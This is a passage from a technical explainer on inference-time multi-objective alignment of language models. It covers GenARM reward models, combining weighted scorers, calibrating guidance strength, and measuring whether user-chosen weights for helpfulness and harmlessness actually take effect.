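$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \log \sum_z e^{r(x,z)},$$

where $z$ runs over all possible responses. The subtracted term does not depend on $y$, so $\hat r$ is equivalent to $r$. And $e^{\hat r(x,y)} = e^{r(x,y)} / \sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$, which is positive and sums to 1 over the responses, so $\hat r$ is the log of a probability distribution. (The sum must be finite, which a limit on response length guarantees.) For example, rewards of 0 for the forgery and 2 for the parody become −2.13 and −0.13. The gap is still 2, and the corresponding probabilities are 12% and 88%.

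Xu and colleagues also prove that each class contains only one such reward. If two differed by some $f(x)$, then one distribution would be $e^{f(x)}$ times the other. Both distributions sum to 1, so $f(x)$ must be zero. The same argument works for rewards of the form $\beta_r \log \pi_r$, which the loss uses.

The theorem concerns the rewards of whole responses. It shows that a suitable $\pi_r$ exists, and a large enough language model could represent this $\pi_r$ because any distribution over responses can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. However, training a small adapter on a few thousand comparisons may not produce it.

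The theorem also does not show that GenARM's token-by-token sampling reaches the optimal policy. That would require the soft values in Zhang's proof, which depend on the base policy, and an ARM is trained without reference to any base policy. In the earlier example with the openings "You" and "No", GenARM would open with "You" 91% of the time even with a perfect ARM, whereas the optimal policy does so 70% of the time.

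### Results on models from 2023

For the main test, Xu and colleagues trained an ARM and a DPO model from the same LLaMA-7B checkpoint on HH-RLHF. They generated answers to 300 test prompts, and GPT-4 judged the answers in pairs. CARDS, one of the methods they compared, repeatedly samples short segments of text and uses an ordinary reward model to decide which to keep.

| GenARM against | Wins plus half of ties | Opponent's time for 128 tokens |
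|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.4% | – |
| CARDS | 57.3% | 87.09 s |
| Transfer-Q | 69.2% | 130.53 s |
| ARGS | 69.4% | 7.74 s |

GenARM took 7.28 seconds. With 300 prompts, chance can easily shift these percentages by three points, so the result against DPO is a tie. The tie held when Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o as judge and got 52.3% against DPO and 70.5% against ARGS. Training an ARM took about as long as training an ordinary reward model of the same size (12,162 seconds against 11,722).

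In weak-to-strong guidance, a scorer trained on a small model steers a larger one. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter ARM from Tulu 2 7B and used it to steer the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Tulu 2. They compared each model against the untuned 7B model on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The steered 70B model recovered over 70% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and its DPO-tuned version. Steering did better than DPO at 7B and nearly as well at 13B.

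The 70% figure depends on the opponent. Against GPT-4, the steered 70B model recovered about half of the gap in raw win rate, and about 60% after a correction for answer length. With that correction, choosing the best of 16 complete answers scored higher against GPT-4 than both GenARM and the DPO-tuned 70B model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's short answers, which the correction favours, and GenARM won the direct comparisons with best-of-16. Best-of-16 also has to generate 16 answers with the large model for every one it returns.

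Shen and colleagues argue that a small scorer limits the large model it steers. They prove that as guidance strength grows without limit, the steered model always picks the token the scorer rates highest, and so imitates the scorer. The proof is correct and is a good reason to avoid extreme strengths, but it has little bearing on moderate ones, where the large model's probabilities still affect the text. It also applies equally to their own method, which multiplies the same kinds of probabilities together during generation.

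### The recipe for several objectives

A builder with $k$ objectives trains $k$ ARMs, each on labels for one objective. The PKU-SafeRLHF-10K dataset suits this well because annotators compared each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two ARMs therefore train on the same texts, and only the labels differ.

Each ARM can be a small addition to a frozen starting model rather than a full model of its own. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only a correction to some of the starting model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. Lin and colleagues used rank 8 on the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers, which came to about 1.5 million trainable parameters per objective on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The ARMs can share one frozen starting model in memory, but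 each still needs its own forward pass at every token.

| | Xu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues, two objectives | Lin and colleagues, three objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Alpaca-7B | Alpaca-7B | TinyLLaMA-1.1B-Chat |
| Steered models | Alpaca 7B and 65B | Alpaca 7B and 65B | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat |
| Data | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | 8,000 pairs from the same set | 10,000 samples from HH-RLHF |
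| $\beta_r$ | 0.5 helpful, 0.01 harmless | 0.01 for both | 0.001 for all |

All three setups used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and a single pass through the data. In the last column, the third objective is humour, and Lin and colleagues scored the responses with three existing reward models. Xu and colleagues used values of $\beta_r$ that differ by a factor of 50 between their two ARMs, so equal weights would not necessarily have given the objectives equal influence. Lin and colleagues used one value for all objectives, which removes that source of imbalance, though others remain.

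### What goes wrong, and how to spot it

Noisy labels shrink the reward gaps between responses. Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer one response to another, but a fifth of the recorded labels are flipped by mistake. The data then show a 74% preference, and the best-fitting reward gap is less than half of what it should be. With several objectives, this distorts the weighting. If the harmlessness labels are noisier than the helpfulness labels, an equal weight on harmlessness will have less effect. The signs of noisy labels are low agreement with held-out labels and unusually small gaps between preferred and rejected responses. Having a second person relabel a few hundred pairs shows how much agreement is possible, and therefore whether the labels or the training are at fault.

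When the labels for two objectives are correlated, their ARMs may learn nearly the same thing. If the more helpful response is also the more harmless one in 90% of pairs, an ARM meant for harmlessness could learn only helpfulness and still reach 90% overall accuracy. Moving weight from one objective to the other would then hardly change the text. The builder should measure each ARM's accuracy on just the pairs where the two labels disagree. A set of 8,000 pairs with 90% agreement has only 800 of these, so the builder may need to collect more.

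*Length bias* arises because each additional token adds a negative log-probability to the sum, so an untrained ARM tends to give long responses lower rewards. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that chooses sets of genomic tools by writing out their names. Summed log-probabilities favoured the shortest string, which stood for using no tools. Averaging over the tokens fixed that, but an ARM cannot easily do the same because the final length is unknown during generation. DPO's reference model offsets some of the effect, since its log-probabilities also fall with length.

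Annotators may themselves prefer answers of a certain length, often longer ones, and the ARM will learn that preference too. To detect either bias, a builder can compare the ARM's accuracy on pairs where the preferred response is longer with its accuracy on pairs where the preferred response is shorter. Another warning sign is that answers get steadily longer or shorter as the guidance strength rises.

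*Mismatched tokenizers* are the easiest problem to detect. GenARM adds the two models' scores token by token, so entry 500 in one vocabulary must be the same token as entry 500 in the other. If the vocabularies have different sizes, the program will usually stop with an error. If only the order differs, the steered text will be nonsense even at low strength. Comparing how the two tokenizers encode some sample texts will show whether they match before any training.

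Choosing models from one family is safest. Otherwise, the builder has to translate the scores from one tokenizer to the other. In *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) decode the scorer's most likely tokens into text, re-encode that text with the steered model's tokenizer, and carry the probabilities over. Less likely tokens get no score of their own, and a token that the steered model's tokenizer splits in two has no exact counterpart. *Ensemble Learning for Large Language Models in Text and Code Generation* (2025) surveys other ways to match tokens, such as finding the fewest edits that turn one sequence into the other.

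*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) offers a cleaner solution for text that already exists. It divides each token's log-probability according to the characters it shares with the other model's tokens, so that the total stays the same. Averaging instead would make a response's score depend on how finely the tokenizer split it. One could use this method to check an ARM's rankings of finished responses across tokenizers, but it does not by itself score every possible next token.

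### Better and cheaper scorers

Shen and colleagues avoid rewarding neutral words by taking token scores from the base model. They prompt it once to be helpful and once to leave out critical information, then compare the probabilities of each token in an annotated response under the two prompts. Tokens with a large difference get a positive reward in preferred responses and a negative one in rejected responses, and all others get zero. A small model learns from these rewards and steers the base model much as an ARM would.

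On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, this method scored 62.1% against GenARM and 61.0% against DPO. Without the rule that sets unimportant tokens to zero, the score against DPO fell to 56.6%. It fell further, to 53.2%, without the loss term that makes the scores of different stretches of a response consistent. Ignoring neutral words therefore seems to help, but probably accounts for less than half of the improvement. The method uses the size of each difference but not its direction, so a rude phrase in an otherwise preferred response would earn a positive reward.

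*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, but does not require the scores to be log-probabilities. Its method, FaRMA, alternates between Bradley–Terry training on finished responses and a second loss that trains the score of each partial text to match the highest score among its one-token extensions. On summaries of Reddit posts with Llama-3.2-1B, FaRMA reached an average reward of 2.05 in 5 minutes. ARGS reached 1.46 in 32 minutes, Controlled Decoding 1.15 in 29 minutes, and a DPO-trained model 2.08 in 2 minutes. The test used only 100 prompts and did not include GenARM.

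FaRMA rates an opening by its best possible ending, however unlikely the base policy is to write it. Rashid and colleagues defend this with an example in which one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. FaRMA always prefers the risky opening, but that opening's soft value is above 4 only when guidance is strong enough: it is 5.3 at $\beta = 1$ and 3.4 at $\beta = 4$. FaRMA's rule therefore suits strong guidance (small $\beta$) but is too optimistic when guidance is weak.

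ARMs can also be very small and trained without human labels. Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer to reduce invented details in models' image descriptions. For each image, the rejected response was the model's ordinary answer, and the preferred response combined its answers to several altered versions of the image. Training took 0.4 hours, compared with 7.5 hours for a method that applied DPO to the 7-billion-parameter model itself. The scorer improved models of up to 27.5 billion parameters. The combined answers tend to be more detailed, so the length checks are especially important for such data.

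Running the scorer at every token still slows generation. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this delay by having a small DPO-trained model draft several tokens at a time, which the large frozen model then checks in a single pass. The large model accepts or rejects each token by comparing its own probability for the token with that of the small model before DPO training. On Llama-3-8B, an answer took 10.7 seconds, against 58.0 for choosing the best of ten and 6.5 without steering. The average reward was 6.14, between the unsteered model's 5.63 and best-of-ten's 6.37. Li and colleagues guarantee that the method reaches the optimal policy if the small model is perfectly aligned, which they acknowledge is hard to verify.

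Another option is to steer only some of the tokens. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) proposes applying the small model's guidance only where that model is confident. Hu and colleagues found that a small value model could align a much larger model by steering only some tokens, and that the best share to steer was often smaller than when the two models were similar in size.

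## Combining the scores and setting their strength

Once a builder has a working scorer for each objective, combining them takes very little code, but choosing the settings is harder. The user supplies the weights, and the builder has to put the scorers on a common scale, set the guidance strength and decide which tokens to score.

### The decoding loop

To answer a prompt with weights $w_1$ to $w_k$ and guidance strength $1/\beta$, the program does the following:

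1. Run the base policy on the text so far, $s$, to get the log-probability of every possible next token.
2. Choose the candidate tokens. With ARMs this can be the whole vocabulary. With a scorer that runs once per candidate, it is usually the base policy's ten or twenty likeliest tokens.
3. Run every scorer on the same text to get its score for each candidate.
4. Multiply each scorer's scores by its weight, add them together, divide by $\beta$, and add the result to the base policy's log-probabilities.
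5. Convert the totals to probabilities with the softmax function, draw a token and append it to the text.
6. Stop if it is the end-of-text token. Otherwise go back to step 1.

An ARM's scores are log-probabilities, so adding them is the same as multiplying probabilities. If $\pi_i$ is the ARM for objective $i$, the rule that Xu and colleagues use is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\prod_i \pi_i(a \mid s)^{w_i/\beta}.$$

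For prefix value functions $V_i$ it is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i V_i(sa)\Big).$$

Average values can be added in this way without error. The average of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their averages, so perfect value functions for single objectives combine into the perfect value function for the mixture, even if they were trained separately. (Soft values don't have this property.)

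Han and colleagues used this to steer a LLaMA 7B model towards summaries that were faithful to the source, covered its main ideas and were concise, with equal weights on all three. The steered model raised every reward and did better than a model trained by reinforcement learning on the sum of the rewards, which kept switching between objectives during training and then collapsed on one of them. They tested only equal weights, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user changes the weights.

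### One step, worked through

This example returns to the prompt about the president's tweets, with "You" as the answer so far. To keep the arithmetic short, it allows only "can", "might" and "cannot" as the next token. The helpfulness ARM favours "can" and the harmlessness ARM favours "cannot". The last three columns show the probabilities the rule gives with $\beta = 1$, and each column is headed by its weights on helpfulness and harmlessness.

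| Next token | Base policy | Helpfulness ARM | Harmlessness ARM | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| might | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| cannot | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the unscaled figure for "can" is $0.6 \times 0.7^{0.8} \times 0.1^{0.2} = 0.285$. The figures for "might" and "cannot" are 0.065 and 0.014. Dividing each figure by the total, 0.364, gives the probabilities in the table.

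At equal weights, the steered probabilities are almost the same as the base policy's because the two ARMs' scores for "can" and "cannot" favor opposite tokens and nearly cancel out. A user who asks for equal helpfulness and harmlessness may see little steering at such a step. This doesn't mean the scorers are faulty, and increasing the strength won't necessarily help.

When the weights are unequal, the strength matters more. At weights of 0.2 and 0.8, halving $\beta$ to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.24, 0.43 and 0.33. The most likely token is now "might", which neither ARM ranks first. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 gives "cannot" about 95% of the probability.

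### Why equal weights need not mean equal influence

In this example the ARMs happen to have similar scales. Suppose the harmlessness ARM ranked the tokens in the same order but had twice the gaps between its log-probabilities, so that it gave "cannot" 0.78 instead of 0.6. At equal weights, the probability of "can" would fall from 0.62 to 0.46. This is the same effect as doubling the weight on harmlessness, even though the user's preferences have not changed.

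ARM training doesn't fix this scale across objectives, as the effects of $\beta_r$ and label noise show. Other rewards have their own scales. For instance, Controlled Decoding defines its length reward as $\log(L/1024)$, where $L$ is the response's length in tokens, so doubling the length always adds 0.69. Its helpfulness and harmlessness reward is a classifier's log-probability, and there is no reason an increase of 0.69 in that reward should matter as much as the same increase in the length reward.

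*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) proves that a scorer's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores over the candidates. A scorer that gives every token 100 therefore has no influence. The paper rescales each scorer's scores in each batch so that its influence depends only on its weight.

GenARM's experiment with two objectives needed a correction of this kind. Xu and colleagues varied the helpfulness coefficient $w_{\text{help}}/\beta$ from 0 to 1 while keeping

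$$\frac{w_{\text{help}}}{\beta} + 0.2\,\frac{w_{\text{harm}}}{\beta} = 1.$$

The harmlessness coefficient could therefore go as high as 5. Converting these coefficients to weights that sum to 1 shows that the guidance strength changed as well:

| Helpfulness coefficient | Harmlessness coefficient | Weights | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.17, 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 5 | 0, 1 | 0.2 |

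So the middle of the sweep is far from equal weights, and the total pull on the base policy is five times as strong at one end as at the other. Xu and colleagues don't explain the factor of 0.2. The training constants would have suggested the opposite correction, because the harmlessness ARM's $\beta_r$ was 50 times smaller, which should eventually produce larger gaps and call for a smaller coefficient. A builder should measure the scales rather than deduce them from the training settings.

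### Calibrating the scales

The measurement needs a few hundred prompts from the intended use, but no new labels:

1. Have the base policy answer the prompts. At a sample of positions in each answer, record every scorer's scores for the candidate tokens.
2. At each position, calculate the standard deviation of each scorer's scores, counting each candidate in proportion to its base probability.
3. Average the squares of these standard deviations over all positions and take the square root. Call the result $c_i$, the scorer's typical spread.
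4. Divide scorer $i$'s output by $c_i$ from then on, which amounts to using $w_i/(\beta c_i)$ as its coefficient.

In the worked example, the spreads are 0.72 for helpfulness and 0.65 for harmlessness. If the harmlessness ARM's gaps were twice as large, its spread would also double, to 1.30, so dividing the gaps by the spread would give the same result as before.

Without weighting by the base probabilities, thousands of tokens that the model would never write could dominate the result. The weighting also connects the spread to the KL divergence. When guidance is weak, a single scorer with weight $w_i$ adds a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_i c_i/\beta)^2$ per token. Scorers with equal spreads, used alone at the same strength, therefore move the base policy about equally far.

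Scorers with equal spread steer the model equally strongly, but they may still differ in accuracy and in how much users notice their effects.

The constant $c_i$ should stay fixed from one token to the next. A harmlessness scorer should give similar scores to the candidate tokens in a recipe and very different scores when the user asks for help with a forgery, and a fixed constant preserves that difference. A very small $c_i$ is a sign of the nearly uniform scores that Hu and colleagues described. Dividing by it would mostly amplify noise, so the builder should repair the scorer before calibrating it.

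### Choosing the guidance strength

Too much guidance degrades the text, and how much is too much varies with the model and the reward. Xu and colleagues used a strength of 1.5 for ARGS on LLaMA-7B, but the same value produced gibberish on the Tulu 2 models, so they lowered it to 0.4, the largest value they found that avoided this. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), which steers image and video generators, reports that every measure of quality rose to a broad peak at moderate strength and then fell. Where the peak fell depended on the reward, so even after calibration, one value of $\beta$ may be too strong for one objective and too weak for another.

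Mudgal and colleagues varied the strength and measured the KL divergence of whole responses from the base model. They concentrated on KL values below 10, because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting beyond that. The measurement takes little extra computation because the decoder already has both probabilities for each token it writes. It adds up $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over each response, and the builder averages the totals over many responses.

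In the worked example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a KL divergence of only 0.08 for the one token, but 125 such tokens would use up a budget of 10. For one scorer with its spread scaled to 1, the approximation above converts a KL divergence of 0.08 per token into a starting value of $\beta = 2.5$. Answers four times as long would need a $\beta$ twice as large to stay within the same budget.

The builder can then try several values above and below the starting strength, both with equal weights and with all the weight on each objective. For each setting, the builder should record the KL divergence, the answer lengths, and the scores from judges not used for steering, and read some of the answers. The weakest guidance that achieves most of the available improvement is usually best, because a user who puts all the weight on one objective removes any cancelling between scorers and pushes the text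 further from the base policy.

Some products could let users set the strength too. Han and colleagues steered Llama-2 7B toward brevity with a single value function, and the average word count fell steadily as they raised the strength. With a value function for formality, the same prompt about data compression produced anything from jokes to technical prose, depending on the strength.

### Choosing the candidate tokens

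Value functions that score one text at a time need more computation for each added candidate. If the base policy needs $m$ units of computation per token and each scorer needs $n$ per candidate, then steering with $k$ candidates and two objectives takes $m + 2kn$ units per token. For a 7-billion-parameter base policy with two 1-billion-parameter scorers and 20 candidates, this is roughly $7 + 40 = 47$, nearly seven times the computation for unsteered text. Two 1-billion-parameter ARMs would reduce the total to about 9, because each scores the whole vocabulary at once.

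*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses ten candidate tokens, as ARGS does. A short list protects against nonsense, since no scorer can promote a token that is very unlikely under the base policy. But it also limits the effect of the weights. If "cannot" ranks eleventh under the base policy, a list of ten excludes it even when the user puts all the weight on harmlessness. To choose the list length $k$, a builder can score the top 100 tokens on a sample of texts and count how often the token with the best combined score falls outside the top 10, 20 or 50. The count should include the most extreme weights that users can select.

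The program also needs a rule for the tokens it doesn't score. Giving them zero is a mistake if the scores are usually negative, because it favors the unscored tokens. With typical scores of −5 and $\beta = 1$, it would multiply each unscored token's probability relative to the scored ones by about 150. Han and colleagues avoid this by giving unscored tokens the candidates' average score. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead excludes all tokens outside the top $N$, which is simpler and makes the limit on the weights explicit.

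### Setting a weight by its result

A builder may know the required result, such as keeping the average harm score of the answers below some limit, but not which weight will produce it. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) find the weight by replacing the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the harm score, and looking for the $\lambda$ that just meets the limit.

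The search for $\lambda$ needs only one set of responses, which the base policy writes by answering each calibration prompt several times. The models score each response for reward $r$ and harm $c$. For a trial value of $\lambda$, the program weights each response by $\exp((r - \lambda c)/\beta)$ and calculates the weighted average harm. This estimates the steered policy's harm without generating any steered text. The average never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so the program can find the value it needs by repeatedly halving the search interval.

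The two responses from the first example illustrate this. The base policy writes the forgery with probability 0.7 and the parody with probability 0.3. Their helpfulness scores are 2 and 1, and their harm scores, the negatives of their harmlessness scores, are 2 and −3. Let $\beta = 2$ and the limit on average harm be 0. At $\lambda = 0$ the average harm is 0.97, so the program searches between 0 and 1. It tries 0.5, 0.25, and 0.375 in turn, and the average harm is −0.38, 0.37, and 0.01, so the required value is just above 0.375.

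At that value the model still writes the forgery 60% of the time, because the very harmless parody offsets the forgery's harm in the average. A limit on average harm is therefore a weak safeguard if a single answer can do serious damage. Chittepu and colleagues note that the limit applies exactly only to methods that sample whole responses according to the formula, and that token-by-token steering with the same $\lambda$ is a heuristic. They also warn that the result may not hold for prompts unlike those in the calibration set. After the search, the builder should run the real decoder on new prompts and measure the harm of its output.

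### GenARM's test with two objectives

Xu and colleagues tested the weighted rule on Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, using the helpfulness and harmlessness ARMs they had trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. They compared the rule with two methods that train the language model itself. Rewarded Soups trains one model for each objective, here with DPO, and averages the models' parameters in the desired proportions. Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains on the weighted sum of rewards and needs a new training run for each set of weights.

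Each method answered 500 prompts at several settings. GPT-4 compared every answer with the unsteered model's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For each quality, a method's score was its percentage of wins plus half its percentage of ties. GPT-4 had instructions to ignore the other quality each time, so a useful answer to a criminal request could score highly for helpfulness, which makes the conflict between the two objectives easier to see.

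GenARM had a better trade-off curve than Rewarded Soups, giving more helpful answers at a given level of harmlessness. It did about as well as multi-objective reinforcement learning, without that method's repeated training. With 500 prompts, the standard error of each score is about two percentage points, so small differences between the curves mean little. The reinforcement-learning runs used reward models from another research group, so the comparison with GenARM mixes the effect of the method with that of the reward models.

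The same 7-billion-parameter ARMs also steered a compressed version of Alpaca-65B and produced a range of trade-offs. Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to train the 65B model, so they did not compare this result with a competing method. The result shows that small ARMs can shift a much larger model along two objectives, but not how much better a trained 65B model would have been.

The published curves show which combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness GenARM can reach, but not whether a user who asks for a particular balance gets it. Testing that would require a measure such as the mean inner product, in addition to the hypervolume of the front.

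### Choosing among blocks of text

The weighted sum can also select longer pieces of text. In the blockwise version of Controlled Decoding, the base policy writes $K$ alternative continuations of $M$ tokens each, and the program keeps the one with the highest score:

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z_1,\dots,z_K} \sum_i w_i V_i(sz_j).$$

It then repeats this from the end of the chosen block until the response ends. This rule has no $\beta$, so the builder strengthens the guidance by sampling more blocks at a time or by choosing more often.

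With response length as the reward, 6 samples per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing the best of 50 complete responses. A bound on the KL divergence helps explain this. One choice among $K$ samples adds at most $\log K - (K-1)/K$, which is 0.96 for 6 samples and 2.93 for 50, so the bound for three successive choices among 6 is about the same as for one choice among 50. Sampling in blocks also lets the program show the user each block as it is finished, whereas best-of-$K$ has to complete every response first.

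On helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise selection didn't match best-of-$K$. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Mudgal and colleagues tried nothing longer than 32 tokens because longer blocks would lose the efficiency advantage over best-of-$K$. With a DPO-trained model, 8 samples per block did about as well as 32 with the original model.

Selecting the highest-scoring block makes scoring errors more harmful, because that block's score is often too high. This probably explains why CD-FUDGE, with its noisier length predictions, did much worse than CD-Q at choosing blocks for length.

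Mudgal and colleagues also combined two rewards. When they selected blocks only for helpfulness and harmlessness, the responses got longer. Adding a negative reward for length kept the responses near their original length but lowered the win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness, so some of the earlier gain had evidently come with the extra length. The experiment can't show whether the longer answers were better or whether the judge, a larger PaLM 2 model, just rated them higher for their length. Changing the balance between the rewards took no retraining, whereas DPO or reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards needs a new training run for each set of weights.

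### Choosing among reasoning steps

Fixed blocks can end in the middle of a sentence or an equation. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the text at natural breaks. A step ends at a blank line in mathematics, at the end of a sentence or paragraph in general questions, and at the end of the tutor's turn in tutoring. The model writes five versions of the next step, and a process reward model, which scores steps instead of finished answers, selects one.

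They trained a separate process reward model for each objective. For mathematical accuracy, the training labels combined a score for the step itself with whether sampled completions reached the right answer. For engagement, a language model judged eight completions of each step, and the step counted as engaging if more than half of them did. Each run used one of these models at a time:

| Guidance | Maths: accuracy | Maths: engagement | Tutoring: accuracy | Tutoring: engagement |
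|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 51.3% | 64.0% | 33.8% |
| Accuracy of steps | 76.3% | 47.2% | 71.3% | 26.6% |
| Accuracy, including the final answer | 79.9% | 45.5% | – | – |
| Engagement | 70.1% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 46.6% |

The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gains in mathematical accuracy are the most reliable, because a program can check the answers. Language models or trained scorers judged the other results. Shen, Xia and colleagues say that scores on untargeted objectives stayed close to their original levels, but guidance for accuracy lowered the tutor's engagement score by about a fifth.

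On general questions, guiding Llama 3.1 8B toward any one of helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness improved all three. Those scores were strongly correlated (0.72 for helpfulness and honesty), but the helpfulness and honesty scores still disagreed on 24% of samples. A user's weights would matter most on those samples.

To combine several objectives, a builder can put the scorers on a common scale and choose the step with the highest weighted sum, though the experiments don't include this. With only five candidates, a small change in the weights will often leave the choice unchanged. Control will therefore be coarser than when the weights adjust token probabilities, but the coarseness should even out over many steps and prompts.

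Accuracy depended on where steps ended. With the best accuracy scorer, it was 79.9% when steps ended at blank lines, 77.2% when they ended every 128 tokens, and 73.0% when they ended every 64 tokens, which gave the scorer the most choices to make.

Shen, Xia and colleagues also replaced some of the scorer's choices with random ones. The unguided model's accuracy was 68.5%, and the step scorer raised it to 76.3%. When half of the choices were random, accuracy was 72.5%, so about half of the improvement was lost. They describe this as keeping 95% of the score, a figure that includes the 68.5% the model reaches without guidance. For engagement, making half of the choices random removed nearly 60% of the improvement.

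Processing the prompt for five candidates need not take five times the computation. Reusing the model's cached work on earlier text, instead of reprocessing all the text at every step, cut the average time in a mathematics test from 165 to 39 seconds. It also preserved the quality of general answers. Without any guidance, generating in steps and reprocessing the text each time lowered the helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.47, while continuing from the cache kept it at 0.575. If stepwise guidance makes answers worse, a builder should check whether the text is being reprocessed at each step before blaming the scorers or the weights.

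## Testing whether the weights have the intended effect

A user who moves weight from helpfulness to harmlessness expects the answers to become more harmless, even if they also become less helpful. To test this, a developer generates answers at many weight settings and scores them on each objective separately.

### The test

1. Choose several hundred prompts that played no part in training or calibration. Include ordinary requests as well as ones that set the objectives against each other.
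2. Choose a grid of weights. With two objectives, steps of 0.1 give 11 settings.
3. Answer every prompt at every setting with the same $\beta$. Also run the unsteered base policy once per setting, to see how much the scores vary by chance.
4. Score the answers with reward models that neither steered the text nor labelled the training data. Average the scores, which gives one point per setting.
5. Plot the points, label each with its weights, and mark the Pareto front.
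6. For each setting, record the KL divergence, answer length, share of refusals and fluency. One measure of fluency is perplexity, which is high when a second language model gives the text a low probability. Repetitive text also has low perplexity, so count repeated phrases too.

With three objectives, the builder must choose which mixtures to test. Lin and colleagues used 36 settings, only six of which weighted all three objectives. In their work on common-agency games, Chen and colleagues used 31, including 13 three-way mixtures. They reason that single-objective settings show whether each scorer works at all, two-objective settings trace a front that is easy to plot, and adding up separate scorers is most fragile when all three objectives compete.

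### Computing hypervolume and mean inner product

Suppose a test with two objectives gives these average rewards:

| Weights | Rewards | Weighted sum | Rewards if the control worked backwards | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 4 | 4 | 4, 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 3 | 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 0 | 4, 1 | 4 | 1, 4 | 1 |

The hypervolume (HV) is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from a reference point, here (0, 0), to each result. The rectangles measure 1 × 4, 3 × 3 and 4 × 1. Counting overlaps once, they cover 4 + 6 + 1 = 11 units. The mean inner product (MIP) is the average of the weighted sums, (4 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3.67.

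If the weights had the opposite of their intended effect, the HV would still be 11, because it depends only on the set of results, not on which weights produced them. The MIP would fall to 1.67.

HV and MIP both depend on the units of the rewards. Doubling the first reward raises the HV to 22 and the MIP to 5.5, even though the answers are the same. Every method's HV doubles, so the HV ranking stays the same, but the MIP ranking may change because the first objective now counts for more. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the MIP ranking, but it makes percentage improvements meaningless. Lin and colleagues report that their single-scorer method raised MIP from 0.80 to 2.59, an increase of 224%. If 5 were added to every helpfulness score, the same improvement would be 54%.

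The grid of weights also affects HV. With 50 candidate tokens, Chen and colleagues got an HV of 261 on weights from 0.1 to 0.8. On a different grid, with steps of 0.2, they got 329 with 20 candidates and 328 with 100. Using 50 candidates is unlikely to be so much worse than using either 20 or 100, so most of the difference probably comes from the grid. HV and MIP are therefore comparable only between methods tested with the same prompts, judges, scales and weights.

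### Measuring control directly

A method can also score well on both metrics without responding to the weights. If it always produced rewards of (3.8, 3.8), its HV would be 14.4 and its MIP 3.8, both better than those of the working control in the example.

An agent that ignores the weights can have a higher HV than one that uses them. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compared game-playing agents that take weights as an input with agents that ignore them. In a team battle game, an agent that ignored the weights had an HV of 1.33, against 0.37 for the adjustable agent, because it had learned to play better. In Snake, the adjustable agent again had the lower HV, and one of its three objectives moved in the opposite direction to its weight.

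Karmakar and colleagues found a similar gap between HV and control in language models. Their method had the highest HV of the six they compared (0.580), but changing the weights had little effect. Its honesty score was 0.649 with all the weight on honesty, lower than the 0.694 it reached at two mixed settings. The unsteered base policy, which doesn't use weights, had an HV of 0.495, higher than best-of-N, ARGS and policy mixing.

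De las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend calculating Spearman's rank correlation between each objective's weight and its reward. The correlation is 1 if the reward always rises with the weight and −1 if it always falls. For Karmakar and colleagues' method, the pooled correlation was 0.21, which they could not distinguish from chance with only seven settings. It was −0.01 when the scorers were not rescaled.

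A negative correlation doesn't always mean that the decoder is faulty. Take two sets of weights, $w$ and $w'$, with the same $\beta$, and let $v$ and $v'$ be the average rewards under their optimal policies. Each policy does at least as well as the other on its own weights. Adding those two inequalities cancels the KL terms and leaves

$$\sum_i (w_i - w'_i)(v_i - v'_i) \ge 0.$$

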